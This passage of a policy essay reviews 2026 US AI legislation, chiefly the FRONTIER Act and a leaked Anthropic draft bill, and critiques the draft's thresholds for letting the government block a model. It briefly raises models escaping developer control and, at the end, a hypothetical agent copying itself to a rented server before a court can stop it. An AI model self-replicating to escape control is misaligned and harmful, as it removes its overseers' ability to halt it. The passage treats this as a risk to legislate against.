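Representatives from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, the leading bill in Congress, on 23 July. It would require risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add rules on containing AI models (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By 17 September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

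Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating a bill of its own, which leaked on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court.

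The bill would also require outside evaluators to check the companies' models and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. But evaluators would not need a licence, and the company they were checking could pay them. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected most strongly to the bill's rules for blocking a model. The court would give no deference to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer and its users. Nathan Calvin of Encode noted that the bill did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The bill would also override state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and it gave the Commerce Department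 no power to set stricter standards as AI improved. Hashim did consider its provisions on security, containment failures and automated research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

The draft fits poorly with what Anthropic had said in public. In June, Amodei had called for mandatory testing that covered loss of control and automated research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied to critics that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legal language and left out some things the company wanted. He said the company's ideas on pacing were so new that staff were still working out whether they could become law (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). Anthropic promised to rewrite the section on state laws, which it called "not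 precise enough".

Amodei took a clearer position in his November essay, writing that federal law should mainly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who had attacked the draft, agreed on these points. Anthropic's next bill will have to write them into legal text.

The rule for blocking a model needs the most work if the aim is to prevent replication. Under the October draft, the government probably could not have stopped OpenAI's hacking tests after the alert in June, because nobody could yet have shown an imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A judge might likewise see no such risk in an agent that is about to copy itself to a rented server, and by the time the danger could be proved, a court order to the developer might no longer be enough to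 stop the agent.
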